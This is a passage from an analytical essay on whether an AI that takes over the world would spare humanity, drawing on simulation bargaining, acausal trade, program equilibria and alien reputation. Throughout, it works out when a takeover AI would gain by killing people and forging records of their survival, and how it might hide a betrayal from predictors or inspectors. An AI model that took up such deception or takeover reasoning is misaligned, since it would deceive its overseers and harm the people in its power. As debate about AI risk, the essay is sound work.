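However, the existence of many counter-simulations doesn't by itself change the AI's best choice. Suppose the AI that gives a probability of two thirds to a paying simulation and one third to base reality comes to believe that counter-simulations outnumber those two possibilities combined by nine to one. Its chance of being in a paying simulation falls to one in 15, and its chance of being in base reality falls to one in 30. The first is still twice the second, so if its treatment of people makes no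 difference in the counter-simulations, its best choice stays the same. To change that choice, the victorious AI would have to reward young AIs for killing or uploading people.

Matolcsi expects humans to win such a bidding war. Running the simulations takes few resources, and most of what a bidder gives up goes to the rewards. An AI that values all planets equally gains one planet by getting rid of people, plus whatever it would have lost to the delay, so it has no reason to offer more than that. Some humans would give up much more than a planet to save the Earth.

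The commenter who raised the problem doubts that simulations should affect the outcome. He imagines Alice and Bob fighting over a pie. If Alice would almost certainly win, Bob might negotiate a share about as small as his chance of winning, and he couldn't enlarge it by promising to simulate Alice many times if he won. Humanity's share might keep it alive for a billion years, or for only one year. Others in the discussion think a hundred-millionth of the universe would be enough, so even quite a small chance of winning could suffice.

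Nate Soares also objects to counting simulations. Suppose that humans survive in only one in a billion branches of history, and simulate the AI a trillion times in each of those. Simulated AIs would then outnumber real ones by a thousand to one. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all branches would compare what the surviving humans can offer in their few branches with what it would give up in all the others. The number of copies of the AI doesn't affect that comparison. Soares first thought the deal required the AI to give up the whole universe. He withdrew that part of his criticism when another commenter pointed out that Matolcsi asks for only one planet.

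Matolcsi agrees that for such an AI, a million simulations that pay ten planets each are worth no more than one that pays ten million. He would still run the million, because some AIs might respond to a high chance of being in a simulation but not to a trade with people they can only predict. The extra simulations would use few resources compared with the payments.

### AIs that planets would not persuade

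Some AIs might have no use for planets because they care only about surviving, or about protecting the signal that rewarded them during training. Matolcsi proposes rewarding these AIs with chances of survival instead. An AI that handed power to a successor with human values would be certain to survive, and it could make sure that the successor protected it. An AI that merely left people alone would have a 50 per cent chance of survival, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would have at most a 25 per cent chance.

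He thinks that such an AI could work out what the simulators wanted, because training would already have taught it to predict which actions earn approval. It has never met the simulators, which makes the prediction harder, but the task is similar. An AI could predict what they want without caring about it, though. Training might leave it caring only about a reward signal on its own hardware, which it could set however it liked after a takeover. The simulators would then have influence over it only because they could switch the hardware off.

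That influence may be weaker than it looks, because an AI that wanted only to survive could conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times and give every copy eternal life. Matolcsi doesn't know how a young AI should weigh this against the humans' offer. He later agreed with commenters that he probably couldn't get such an AI to hand over the universe, since others could make it similar offers, but sparing people would still take few resources and improve its chances. Soares adds that an AI that counted each copy's experiences might treat the scheme as a threat and refuse to give in, so that nobody would have a reason to threaten it.

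Other AIs might want rewards that it would be wrong for the simulators to give. For example, training on human data could leave an AI with strong wishes about what happens to people, and letting it act them out on ten planets might be an atrocity. Matolcsi would try to negotiate a substitute. If the AI most enjoyed hunting foxes, he might offer it 30 planets instead of ten, stocked with robot foxes that feel nothing. He accepts that no compromise may be possible with some AIs, and that an AI that foresaw this would have no reason to hold back.

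An AI might also ignore the argument. One commenter expects this by default, and says that humans who find simulation arguments compelling are wrong to assume an AI would share their confusion. Another thinks an AI that accepted such offers would fall for too many swindles to ever take over the world. A defender of the proposal replies that it isn't a swindle, because on average the AI ends up with more of what it wants.

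Matolcsi himself counts this among the most serious objections. He guesses that an AI with no patience for such reasoning would struggle to carry out the complicated plot a takeover requires. But he notes that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never give up anything real for a simulator they had never seen. An AI with a similar temperament could kill everyone even though sparing them would have served its goals better.

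## The view that a partner who predicts the AI cannot be fooled by a record

An AI that forged a record of happy, living humans could not deliver it to an acausal partner. A civilisation in another branch of history receives no light, radio signals or archives from the AI's world. It has to work out what the AI did from what it knows about how people build AIs and how those AIs make choices.

In a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi suggests that humans who had succeeded could begin by simulating the creation of AIs many times to see what goals emerged. If the sample was fair, paperclip-makers would turn up in it about as often as they do in the branches where humans failed. A commenter objected that if it takes 100 bits to describe what an AI wants, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible AIs, which is too many to deal with. Matolcsi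 replied that each surviving branch could use a quantum random number generator to pick one AI and trade only with that one. An AI that arises in one in 10<sup>30</sup> failed branches would then have a trading partner in the same fraction of surviving branches.

The humans would also have to predict how each AI treats the people in its power. One commenter hopes they could do this by reasoning about the AI without running it, which would avoid creating a mind that might suffer. Matolcsi thinks it about equally likely that they would need some kind of simulation.

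### The dilemma for a forger

However the partner makes its prediction, the case against forging has four steps:

1. The partner pays an AI only if it predicts that the AI would spare people.
2. The AI can't send the partner anything, so a record adds nothing to what the partner knows.
3. A plan to kill people and fake their survival is part of the AI's policy. A partner that predicts the policy correctly therefore predicts both the killing and the fake.
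4. The partner doesn't pay, and the AI has wasted whatever it spent on the forgery.

Accurate prediction would expose a forger, but poor prediction doesn't help it either, because it leaves no trade to cheat on. In his 2022 rebuttal, Soares imagined people who have an AI locked in a box. They glance at its code and guess that there is an even chance it would give them half the universe if they let it out. An AI that intends to betray them looks the same, so they would release that one too. Keeping the bargain therefore gains the AI nothing, and people who understood this would have no reason to offer one.

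Most real predictions would fall somewhere between these extremes. As before, let *R* be the value of the reward, *c* the cost of genuine survival, *p* the chance of payment after genuine survival and *q* the chance after a substitute. An AI that kills everyone and forges nothing also has a chance *q* of payment, because the partner wouldn't have seen the forgery anyway. So an AI that is going to kill people should save itself the trouble of forging. It should spare them if

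(*p* − *q*) × *R* > *c*.

A partner that is right 60 per cent of the time, whatever the AI does, rewards 60 per cent of the AIs that spare people and 40 per cent of those that don't. An AI that spares people is therefore 20 percentage points more likely to be rewarded, so the reward has to be worth more than five times what the AI gives up by sparing them. If the partner is right 51 per cent of the time, the reward has to be worth more than 50 times what the AI gives up. A partner that predicts poorly might still be able to offer enough, because sparing people takes so few resources.

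If the partner overrates its own accuracy, an AI can gain more by killing people than by sparing them, whether or not it keeps a false archive. Suppose the partner believes it is right 60 per cent of the time and offers 6*c*, but is really right only 55 per cent of the time. The AI then gains 2.3*c* on average by sparing people, after subtracting the *c* it gives up to do so, and 2.7*c* by killing them.

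### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have a formal model of players who decide by examining each other. They usually apply it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version in Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player one more point than cooperating, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each.

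In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. A pair of programs is in program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Caspar Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the simplest example to work by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s. Their program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, they get 2 points each, and a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1.

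Critch calls this program IsMeBot and shows that it is fragile. Adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Humans and a paperclip-making AI are unlikely to run identical code, so they would need a program that based its choice on what the other program does.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) introduces FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement that both FairBots cooperate were provable, each would find the proof and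 cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both cooperate. Critch extended this kind of result to programs with limited computing power.

Suppose the partner submits FairBot, and the AI chooses among three programs. The AI cooperates by sparing people, and the partner cooperates by making paperclips.

| The AI's program | What it prints | What it does | FairBot's response | The AI's points |
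|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Nothing | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 |
| Open defector | Nothing | Defects | Defects | 1 |
| Forger | "I cooperated" | Defects | Defects | 1, less the cost of printing |

FairBot reads the forger's instructions to print the message and to defect. The printed message isn't a move in the game, so it doesn't help FairBot prove that the forger cooperates. The forger does slightly worse than a program that defects openly.

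A program can also run the other program to see what it does. But the other program may be running the first, which is running the other, and so on without end. Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. His program cooperates without running the other program a small fraction of the time, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs it and copies its move. Sooner or later one of the nested runs cooperates without running another, and the rest copy it. He later developed the approach with Emery Cooper in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). Against this program, the forger gets 3 points 5 per cent of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.1, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

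Two civilisations that had never met might choose different methods of checking. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, the various programs that rely on proofs cooperate with one another. There is much less evidence about programs that learn. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) mentions only one published study of machine learning in this setting, by Hutter in 2020. Some of Hutter's learners settled on mutual cooperation, but they played simple games and used Oesterheld's program structure, which left them only a few parameters to learn.

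In these games, each program receives the other's exact code, but an acausal partner has to reconstruct the AI's code or reason about AIs of that general type. The model shows why a printed claim is useless against a good reader, but it doesn't show that a partner in another branch would be a good reader.

### Choices made before the AI can predict anyone

A trade also requires the AI to predict the partner. It has to work out that someone might care about the people in its power, and what that party would offer in return. A commenter on Matolcsi's post points out that the choices that require the AI to give up the most come during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be good at such predictions. In that case, its treatment of people would not depend on anything the partner did. A partner who knows this has no reason to reward those early choices, and the AI has no reason to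 expect a reward.

In the program game, this AI resembles a program that defects without reading the other's code. A partner can predict it perfectly and still have no influence over it, so the people die even though nobody has deceived anyone.

The commenter thinks that a clear and binding commitment from humanity might help, since a young AI could read about the offer instead of deducing it. But people can't carry out their commitment if the AI has killed them, so aliens, or humans in other branches, would have to have made similar commitments. Another participant says that in the usual account of acausal trade, both sides are superintelligences with as much time to think as they like. An AI could take that time after the takeover, but this wouldn't help the people it had already killed.

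An AI that killed everyone when it was young might later understand the trade and regret having missed it. A false history might seem most useful to it then. The forgery would come too late to help, because the partner also predicts the AI's early behaviour.

### Could an AI make itself hard to predict?

An AI could try to change what a predictor would find in its code instead of forging a record. In his 2022 rebuttal, Soares described an AI whose mind people mostly understood, except for a few obscure parts. It would look to them like a trustworthy trading partner. But one of the obscure parts could make it cooperate only with beings who understood it well enough to find a hidden password, so it would deal honestly with alien superintelligences and betray humans. Soares said that an AI has a strong reason to let people understand it if it would really cooperate, but an even stronger reason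 to seem understandable while planning to betray them.

In his example, humans examine an AI that is in front of them. The partners in an acausal trade would be civilisations with their own superintelligences, and the AI would have to find a gap in their understanding without meeting them.

To fool a cautious partner, the AI would have to give it mistaken reasons to expect that the AI would spare people. Being impossible to understand wouldn't be enough, because the partner could refuse to reward an AI it couldn't read, just as FairBot defects against any program whose cooperation it can't prove. The drawback of this caution is that an honest AI with an equally confusing mind would also get nothing, so the prospect of a reward would give it no reason to spare anyone.

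The AI would also have to rewrite itself, and its policy would produce that decision just as it would produce the decision to forge an archive. A partner that started from the AI's training could follow it up to the point where it began adding the hidden parts. The AI might escape this if training had already given it a mind that outsiders misread, but that would be luck rather than a plan. It would also have to know that outsiders misread it, since an AI unsure how a partner read it would be taking a chance by killing people.

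### What surviving branches could pay

Even a partner that predicts the AI perfectly needs enough resources to reward it, and Soares doubts that the humans in surviving branches would have them. People who give humanity a 20 per cent chance of building a friendly AI are describing their own uncertainty, which doesn't imply that 20 per cent of the branches that start from today will turn out well. The outcome might already be nearly settled without anyone knowing what it is. If survival depended on 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, only one branch in about 40 billion trillion would survive. Soares estimates that if those survivors offered everything they had, they would still struggle to secure a single star for the people in the other branches.

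Matolcsi and another commenter argued that this figure was hard to reconcile with Soares's decision to work on AI safety. The commenter supposed that Soares's existence lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one in 10 billion, and that a single quantum event before his birth could have led to someone else being born instead. One event could then change humanity's chances by about one in 10 billion, vastly more than one in 40 billion trillion.

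Soares replied that he had meant the 75 coincidences as the point at which survivors would no longer have enough to trade for a star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. He thought 75 would very likely be enough to save a doomed world if the coincidences could start 50 years ago, because they could change who was born. If they started today, he guessed it would take more, but he said he hadn't thought about it in detail.

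People in a branch that split from ours last year might think of us as themselves, but if we are doomed, most of them probably are too. Branches that split off a century ago may include many more survivors, but those survivors would see us as one of a huge number of lost populations, with no special claim on their help.

Other parties might also bid for the AI's cooperation. Soares imagines a staple-making AI in another doomed branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip-maker turns its last planet into staples. Matolcsi thinks few AIs would outbid humans for the Earth, since they have nothing here that they already want to protect. But a paperclip-maker would prefer the staple-maker's offer if it yielded more paperclips, whether or not it cared about the Earth.

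Soares also thought at first that survivors would waste most of their payments on civilisations that had never existed. He compared the real ones to thin, wiggly curves on a disk. Choosing a point on the disk is easy, but choosing one on a curve is much harder. If one in a billion of the related branches survived, and each was still 50 bits short of knowing which civilisations were real, he thought they couldn't buy a star. He considered a shortfall of 1,000 bits quite plausible, in which case they could buy practically nothing.

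He conceded this point to Matolcsi while they were negotiating the terms of a bet. He agreed that even if the survivors' guesses were spread widely, AIs that took the offers would on average control more than AIs that refused. An AI that couldn't tell which situation it was in should therefore accept. He still held that the scheme comes down to a sale to local aliens.

### The insurance pool

Some participants in the discussion imagine a larger group of partners, in which young civilisations that don't yet know whether they can build a friendly AI all adopt the same policy. Those that succeeded would reward the AIs of those that failed for sparing their makers. Matolcsi later said that he would emphasise this description more if he rewrote his post. He would also assume that the civilisations don't know at first how large their universes are, so that those with more resources would help those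 with less.

The premium depends on how many members fail. Suppose compensating an AI for sparing its makers takes a hundred-millionth of a universe, Matolcsi's upper estimate of the loss from a year's delay.

| Civilisations that succeed | Failures each one must cover | Share of its universe |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 1 | One hundred-millionth |
| One in a thousand | 999 | About one hundred-thousandth |
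| One in a billion | About a billion | About ten whole universes |

Soares expects high premiums because he thinks failures would be correlated. Civilisations that resemble ours may fail for the same reasons we do, and insurance works badly when everyone claims at once, as when all the houses in a town burn down on the same night. Another commenter suggests that more competent aliens might help even if every civilisation like ours failed. But an unusually competent civilisation has less reason to join once it knows it doesn't need the insurance.

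By the time a civilisation knows it has succeeded, it can no longer benefit from the pool. Matolcsi thinks its decision to contribute is still connected with ours, because similar people who reason in similar ways tend to decide alike. In that sense, he says, our willingness to contribute is part of what saves us. Soares compares this to a child who sees a firefighter rescue a woman and says, "I would have done the same if I were big and strong." Soares gives almost all the credit to the firefighter.

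If the pool covers only those who would have contributed, its members have to predict both the AIs and one another. A civilisation might hope to be rescued if it failed, but plan to keep all its planets if it succeeded. Since the members never meet, a public promise to contribute would help it no more than a forged archive helps an AI. Members that rescued people out of kindness wouldn't need to check whether those people would have contributed, and the rescue wouldn't depend on any promise.

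An AI might also try to satisfy the pool while doing very little. Soares suggests that an AI that had heard about the insurance might toss quantum coins and let humanity live on in only a tiny fraction of branches. A partner that correctly predicted only whether some humans survived could still end up rewarding the AI for almost nothing. One that predicted the AI's whole policy would see the coin toss and could reward the AI in proportion to the fraction of branches in which people lived.

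### Rescue simulations

Soares also questions the pool because its members could use their resources to simulate the lost people at home, without giving the AI anything. They wouldn't have to arrange a trade, and he doesn't think working out whom to rescue would clearly be harder than working out what the AI wanted. Another commenter suggests that a friendly AI could do this by simulating many possible worlds, looking for people who were about to die, and moving them into a life in its own world.

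The partner would choose this substitute, and the AI wouldn't have to deceive anyone. The people in the AI's world would still die, and the AI would receive nothing.

It might be impossible to recreate a particular person on purpose. A commenter on Matolcsi's post proposes that branches could solve this by trading resurrections. Each branch would create people at random, and anyone who didn't match a person lost from that branch would match someone lost from another. If enough branches took part, every possible person would come back somewhere.

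The partners most likely to detect a forged record may also have the least need to trade with an AI. If a civilisation can reconstruct a takeover well enough to see how an AI treats each person, it may know enough to recreate those people itself. But a civilisation could probably predict whether an AI would kill everyone without knowing what any victim remembered, just as FairBot can prove that a program defects without knowing anything about the player who submitted it. Such a partner could detect the killing and still be unable to recreate the people who died.

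It would also have to regard a rescue simulation as good enough. One commenter guesses that it is common to care only about base reality, and people who do might not accept a simulated life as a replacement for one lost there. Matolcsi admits that arguments for simulating people at home have made him more sympathetic to the view that only the total amount of good matters. He would still give up some planets to let people on Earth keep living in the ordinary way, because his desire for this carries far more than a hundred-millionth of the weight in his decisions.

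## Whether a good record earns trust if it could be forged

Alien observers are easier to deceive than simulators or acausal partners, because they must rely on whatever evidence reaches them, perhaps millions of years after the takeover. Several writers still think an AI might spare humanity because aliens could one day want to know how it treated its creators.

### The argument from reputation

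In their 2023 open letter, James Miller and his co-authors tell a future superintelligence that treating humans well may signal to aliens that it is trustworthy, which could help it escape situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Other AIs might regard killing people and taking their possessions as a breach of property rights, and be less willing to trade with an AI that had done so. Living humans could serve as ambassadors to biological aliens, some of whom might be distant relatives if life on Earth and life on their planet came from the same source.

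*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) develops the argument using Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model. In this model, some civilisations expand through space very quickly, but they are so rare and so young that their light hasn't reached us yet. If the model is right, Earth's AI can expect to meet others, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. It doesn't know where they are or what they value. If they took it for a ruthless maximiser, they might attack it or exclude it from alliances and agreements to share resources. Keeping humans alive would hedge against this using fairly few resources, and the AI would have a reason to do it even if the aliens turned out not to exist.

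A reputation might matter less if AIs could read each other's minds. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* considers a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that AIs might inspect one another, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent both. Earth's AI could then check whether an alien AI cared about creators, and would have less reason to keep humans around if the alien AI didn't. The post replies that an AI that opens its mind to a stranger may expose weaknesses, and that the stranger may be faking its trustworthiness. Aliens could look at a living human population without either side having to open its mind. But this is an advantage only if a thriving population is harder to fake than a trustworthy mind.

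The AI might also want a good reputation among the agents it creates. Since no message can travel faster than light, it would have imperfect control over its distant agents, which might develop their own goals. Miller and his co-authors suggest that sparing humanity would help establish a norm against eliminating one's creators, which would protect the AI. Turchin has imagined a similar "great universal deal" covering humans, aliens, the owners of simulations and the AI's own future versions. An AI that lied to aliens about its past would have to deceive its own agents too, or trust them to keep the secret.

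### A rule broadcast to other stars

In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (November 2025), James Miller and Turchin, who posts online as avturchin, proposed using existing radio transmitters to warn aliens that Earth may soon produce an unfriendly superintelligence. Such an AI might spread by sending out instructions for building a copy of itself. Miller and Turchin would therefore advise listeners not to run or build anything based on a message from Earth until they had verified that no malicious AI controlled the planet.

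The message could also propose that aliens treat an AI more favourably if it has treated its creators well, and that humans do the same for any AI the aliens create.

The rule is meant to influence the AI on Earth as well as the aliens. It would become part of the AI's training data, and the AI wouldn't know who had received the broadcast. One proposed target is the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. The AI would have to wait about five million years before it could take silence from there as evidence that nobody had heard, and until then it would have some reason to keep people alive.

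A participant in the discussion of *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* describes how aliens might enforce the rule. Suppose the warning stops the AI from taking over a civilisation in Andromeda by radio, so the AI sends a ship at 90 per cent of the speed of light. The ship arrives about 280,000 years after the warning. By then the Andromedans may have defences strong enough to resist it, and they might avenge humanity if the AI had wiped it out.

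Other commenters doubt that the message would reach anyone it could help. One says only aliens about as advanced as us would benefit from a warning, and that this stage might last a couple of centuries. Another asks whether even a civilisation just like ours at the nearest star could pick up the signal. Defenders reply that broadcasting takes few resources and that more advanced civilisations may have far larger receivers. Such civilisations might not need the warning, but they could still apply the rule.

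To apply the message's rule, aliens need to know how the AI treated people, but the message's warning gives them a reason to distrust whatever they hear from Earth. Miller and avturchin accept that the warning could also make aliens suspicious of a friendly AI. A commenter sees an advantage in exposing the future AI as potentially misaligned, because it would then have to "double down to pretend to be aligned". The AI could do this by treating people well or by putting more effort into a forgery.

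### What makes a signal worth believing

*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* says that faking evidence of human well-being would take more resources than providing the real thing, and would presumably be too difficult. It later concedes that if faking is easy and checking is hard, an AI might kill everyone and fabricate the evidence. Those conditions seem to me the safer assumption. A superintelligence would need very little matter or energy to produce footage and documents about an imaginary population, though it would need more if aliens demanded to meet the people.

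In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained when this kind of evidence can work. In a simple version of his model, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and unproductive workers are worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. They offer a wage of 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Education doesn't make anybody more productive, but each unit of it costs unproductive workers 1 and productive workers 0.5, perhaps because unproductive workers find studying harder.

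Suppose employers require 1.5 units of education. An unproductive worker would give up 1.5 to raise their wage by 1, so they don't get the education. A productive worker gives up only 0.75 for the same raise, so they do. Employers can therefore rely on a diploma as a sign of productivity. If anyone could buy a convincing fake for 0.1, every worker would have a diploma and employers would learn nothing from it.

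To earn trust, a good record should be harder for a dishonest AI to produce than for an honest one, but forgery makes it easier. An honest AI gives up a planet, and perhaps a head start in colonising the universe, while a forger gives up only the resources the forgery takes.

Even a genuine record might be weak evidence of an AI's character. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* compares an AI that spares its creators to a philanthropist who gives away a tiny fraction of their wealth for their reputation, and suggests that a much more generous AI would be more convincing. This is a problem for the reputational argument, which relies on sparing people taking few of the AI's resources. Miller and avturchin's rule avoids this problem because it rewards an AI for what it did, whatever its motive. But aliens applying the rule would still need to know whether the AI really spared its creators.

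An AI could also keep people alive and fake their happiness. The post quotes a friend of its author who asked, "What if we were just nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras?" Aliens who saw these people would correctly think they were human and alive, but would be wrong about how they were being treated.

### How much a good record should change an alien's estimate

Suppose that out of every 1,000 AIs that overthrow their creators, 200 spare them and 800 kill them. All 200 that spared their creators have a good record to show. The more of the other 800 that can forge an equally good one, the less an alien should trust an AI because of its record.

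| Share of killers with an equally good record | Genuine records | Forged records | Chance that a good record is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 720 | 22% |
| 10% | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| 1% | 200 | 8 | 96% |

Before seeing any record, the alien should put the chance that an AI spared its creators at 20 per cent. If 90 per cent of AIs that killed their creators can forge a good record, seeing one raises that chance by less than two percentage points. If only 1 per cent can, the alien can be almost sure that the record is true.

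If an alien needed only even odds that an AI had spared its creators, it could rely on a good record as long as no more than a quarter of killers could forge one. If it wanted to be 90 per cent sure, the limit would be just under 3 per cent. The real share would be hard to find out, because successful forgeries would look like genuine records. Aliens that had never caught a forger couldn't tell whether the AIs they had met were all honest or all very good liars.

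Every AI that spared its creators has a good record, so an AI without one would reveal that it hadn't spared its own. An AI that killed its creators might therefore forge a record just to avoid standing out, even if aliens wouldn't give it much credit for having one.

### When sparing people beats forging

The AI's choice also depends on what happens if aliens catch it forging. Let *V* be the reward for an AI that aliens believe spared its creators, *C* what the AI gives up to spare them, and *c* what it gives up to forge a record. Let *d* be the chance that aliens detect the forgery, and *L* the penalty they impose if they do.

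An AI that spares people gets *V* − *C*. A forger gets *V* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails, and it pays *c* either way, so on average it gets

(1 − *d*)*V* − *dL* − *c*.

Sparing people is better when

*C* − *c* < *d*(*V* + *L*).

The left side is what the AI saves by forging, and the right side is its expected loss from being caught, including both the missed reward and the penalty.

Suppose again that the reward is worth ten times what the AI gives up by sparing people, and that it gives up almost nothing by forging. Without a penalty, the AI does better by sparing people if the chance of detection is above 10 per cent, as with any substitute that requires almost no sacrifice. If aliens also impose a penalty nine times as large as the reward, this threshold falls to 1 per cent. But if detection is impossible, the AI should forge whenever it gives up less by forging than by sparing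 people, however large the reward and penalty are.

### How the reward could disappear

Aliens can do this calculation too. As *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* points out, if they expect AIs to fake the evidence, they may not bother asking for it, "collapsing the signalling equilibrium entirely". The equilibrium is the stable arrangement in which AIs spare people because aliens believe good records, and aliens believe good records because most of them are true. If forgery is cheap and undetectable, it could break down in four steps:

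1. AIs that would have spared people only for the reward kill them and forge records.
2. Fewer of the good records are now genuine. If half of the 200 AIs in the earlier example make this switch, and 90 per cent of all killers can forge, only 100 of 910 good records are genuine. A good record then implies an 11 per cent chance that the AI spared its creators.
3. Aliens stop rewarding AIs for good records.
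4. An honest AI now gets no reward either, so the next AI to take over has no reason to spare people for the aliens' sake.

If forgeries can't be detected, a record of sparing one's creators therefore earns no reward, and an AI hoping for that reward has no reason to fake the record or to spare anyone. Some AIs might still spare their creators out of affection, but they couldn't prove it.

The rewards might not disappear altogether. If records earned nothing, AIs would stop forging them, and the remaining records would become more believable. Aliens might then start rewarding them again, which would bring the forgers back. The average reward for a good record could settle at about what an AI gives up to forge one, because anything higher would attract more forgers. But an AI would give up more than that by sparing people, so the reward wouldn't persuade it to spare them. Rewarding every good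 record despite the poor odds that it was genuine wouldn't help either, because forgers would get the same reward as honest AIs and give up less for it.

People could similarly lose the ability to make credible offers to AIs. *Being honest with AIs* notes that researchers can learn more about an AI's behaviour by placing it in many different made-up situations. But an AI that expects this may doubt that any situation is real. If someone then genuinely offers to pay it for evidence that it is misaligned, it may suspect another test and withhold the evidence.

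### Why a forger might hesitate

The collapse depends on forgeries being almost certain to succeed, because even a tiny chance of detection can make honesty the better choice when the stakes are high enough. Suppose an AI that spares people loses a hundred-millionth of the universe, Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay. Suppose also that a forger caught by aliens would end up with 1 per cent less of the universe than an honest AI, through war or exclusion from trade. Sparing people is then better for the AI if the chance of detection is above one in a million.

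An AI would need to know a lot about its audience to be that confident. It would have to prepare the forgery before meeting the aliens, who might be millions of years ahead of it and have methods it hadn't thought of. It might also have to deceive many civilisations. If each of 100 civilisations had an independent 1 per cent chance of catching it, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did. The chance would be lower if they all checked the same way, since a forgery that got past one would probably get past the others. An AI that had really spared people wouldn't need to guess what methods the aliens used.

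*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* adds that an AI that has preserved its creators has a reason to make this easy to verify. It might welcome outside observers or build durable records. Aliens could then be suspicious of any AI that refused inspection. But a forger could stage evidence for the inspectors, so openness helps only if it makes the deception easier to detect. The post admits that it has no strong answer to forged evidence and calls this one of the weaker links in its argument.

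Whether an AI forges may also depend on how it makes decisions. An AI that follows causal decision theory chooses the action that causes the best results, so it may reason that one more forgery will hardly affect how much aliens trust records in general. An AI that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were choosing for every agent that uses the same decision procedure. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that an AI of this kind has the strongest motive to preserve its creators. By the same reasoning, it couldn't expect to be the only forger among honest records, because if it forged, AIs like it would forge too. If there were enough of them, they would all do better by sparing people and keeping records credible. But aliens would have to recognise such AIs, since an AI that decides differently could forge the same record.

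### Aliens who are absent, indifferent or impressed by power

The AI has to bear the cost of sparing people whether or not it ever meets aliens who care. If it puts the chance of meeting them at *a*, sparing people beats forging only when

*C* − *c* < *a* × *d*(*V* + *L*).

In the example of a year's delay, if *a* is one in a thousand, the chance of detection has to be above one in a thousand instead of one in a million. If *a* is below one in a million, sparing people isn't worthwhile even if aliens would be certain to detect a forgery.

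Such aliens may not exist. The grabby aliens model relies on contested assumptions about how typical humans are as observers and whether advanced civilisations generally expand. One commenter on Miller and avturchin's proposal argues that aliens can't be at all common, since otherwise the galaxies would already be full. The AI could also revise its estimate of how likely aliens are as it explored. If it had spared people only for its reputation, it would have less reason to keep sparing them with each empty galaxy it found.

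If aliens exist, they may not care what happened to humans. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* summarises Yudkowsky's argument that human kindness depended on many accidents of history, so aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being nice. Selfish aliens could still be interested in the record, because it might show how the AI treats weaker parties. But many of the aliens an AI meets could be AIs that killed their own makers, and they would have little reason to punish another AI for doing the same.

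Humanity might also be too unimportant to affect negotiations between superintelligences. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* compares humans to honey bees, which have been useful to people but have not influenced strategy. But countries sometimes object to one another's treatment of animals, as Australia has objected to Japanese whaling, and aliens might care about humans to the same limited extent.

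Other aliens might judge an AI only by its power, such as how many stars it controlled and how well it could defend them. An AI that had delayed its expansion to spare people might then look slightly weaker. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* notes that an AI could even be tempted to kill people as evidence of its own ruthlessness if it followed evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. Such an AI might see sparing people as a sign that it would get on well with others, or killing them as a sign that it was the efficient, ruthless kind of agent that survives.

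An AI that expected to meet only aliens like these would have no use for a good record, whether true or forged. If it didn't know which kind it would meet, it would have some reason to delay killing people, because it couldn't undo the killing. But this reason would last only until it found out.

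## What an outside observer could check

Whether an AI would gain by forging a good record depends on how likely aliens are to detect the forgery, which depends on what they could examine. Some evidence would have left Earth before the takeover and would be beyond the AI's reach. The AI would control most of the rest for thousands or millions of years before anyone came to look.

### Light from Earth

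In their open letter, Miller and his co-authors suggest that aliens who had picked up signals from Earth, or were already watching it, might be able to distinguish surviving humans from recently created ones. The AI can't retrieve those signals because they travel at the speed of light, faster than any ship it could send after them.

The letter gives no figures, but the timing can be calculated for an example. If an observer lives 100 million light years away and the AI starts spreading at 99 per cent of the speed of light on the day it takes over, light from that day reaches the observer after 100 million years. The AI arrives about a million years later. Until then, an observer with a good enough telescope could watch the first million years of the AI's rule over Earth. If the AI travelled at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, the observer would have only about 100,000 years to watch.

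To see the Earth as a disc rather than a point in visible light from that distance, the telescope would need to be about 50 million kilometres across, a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An array of smaller telescopes could cover the same width by combining their light, but the Earth would still be a single blurred spot. To make out details a metre wide, enough to show something the size of a person, the array would have to be 67 light years wide. It would also need a vast collecting area, because a square metre of mirror would catch roughly one photon of sunlight reflected from Earth every two or three million years.

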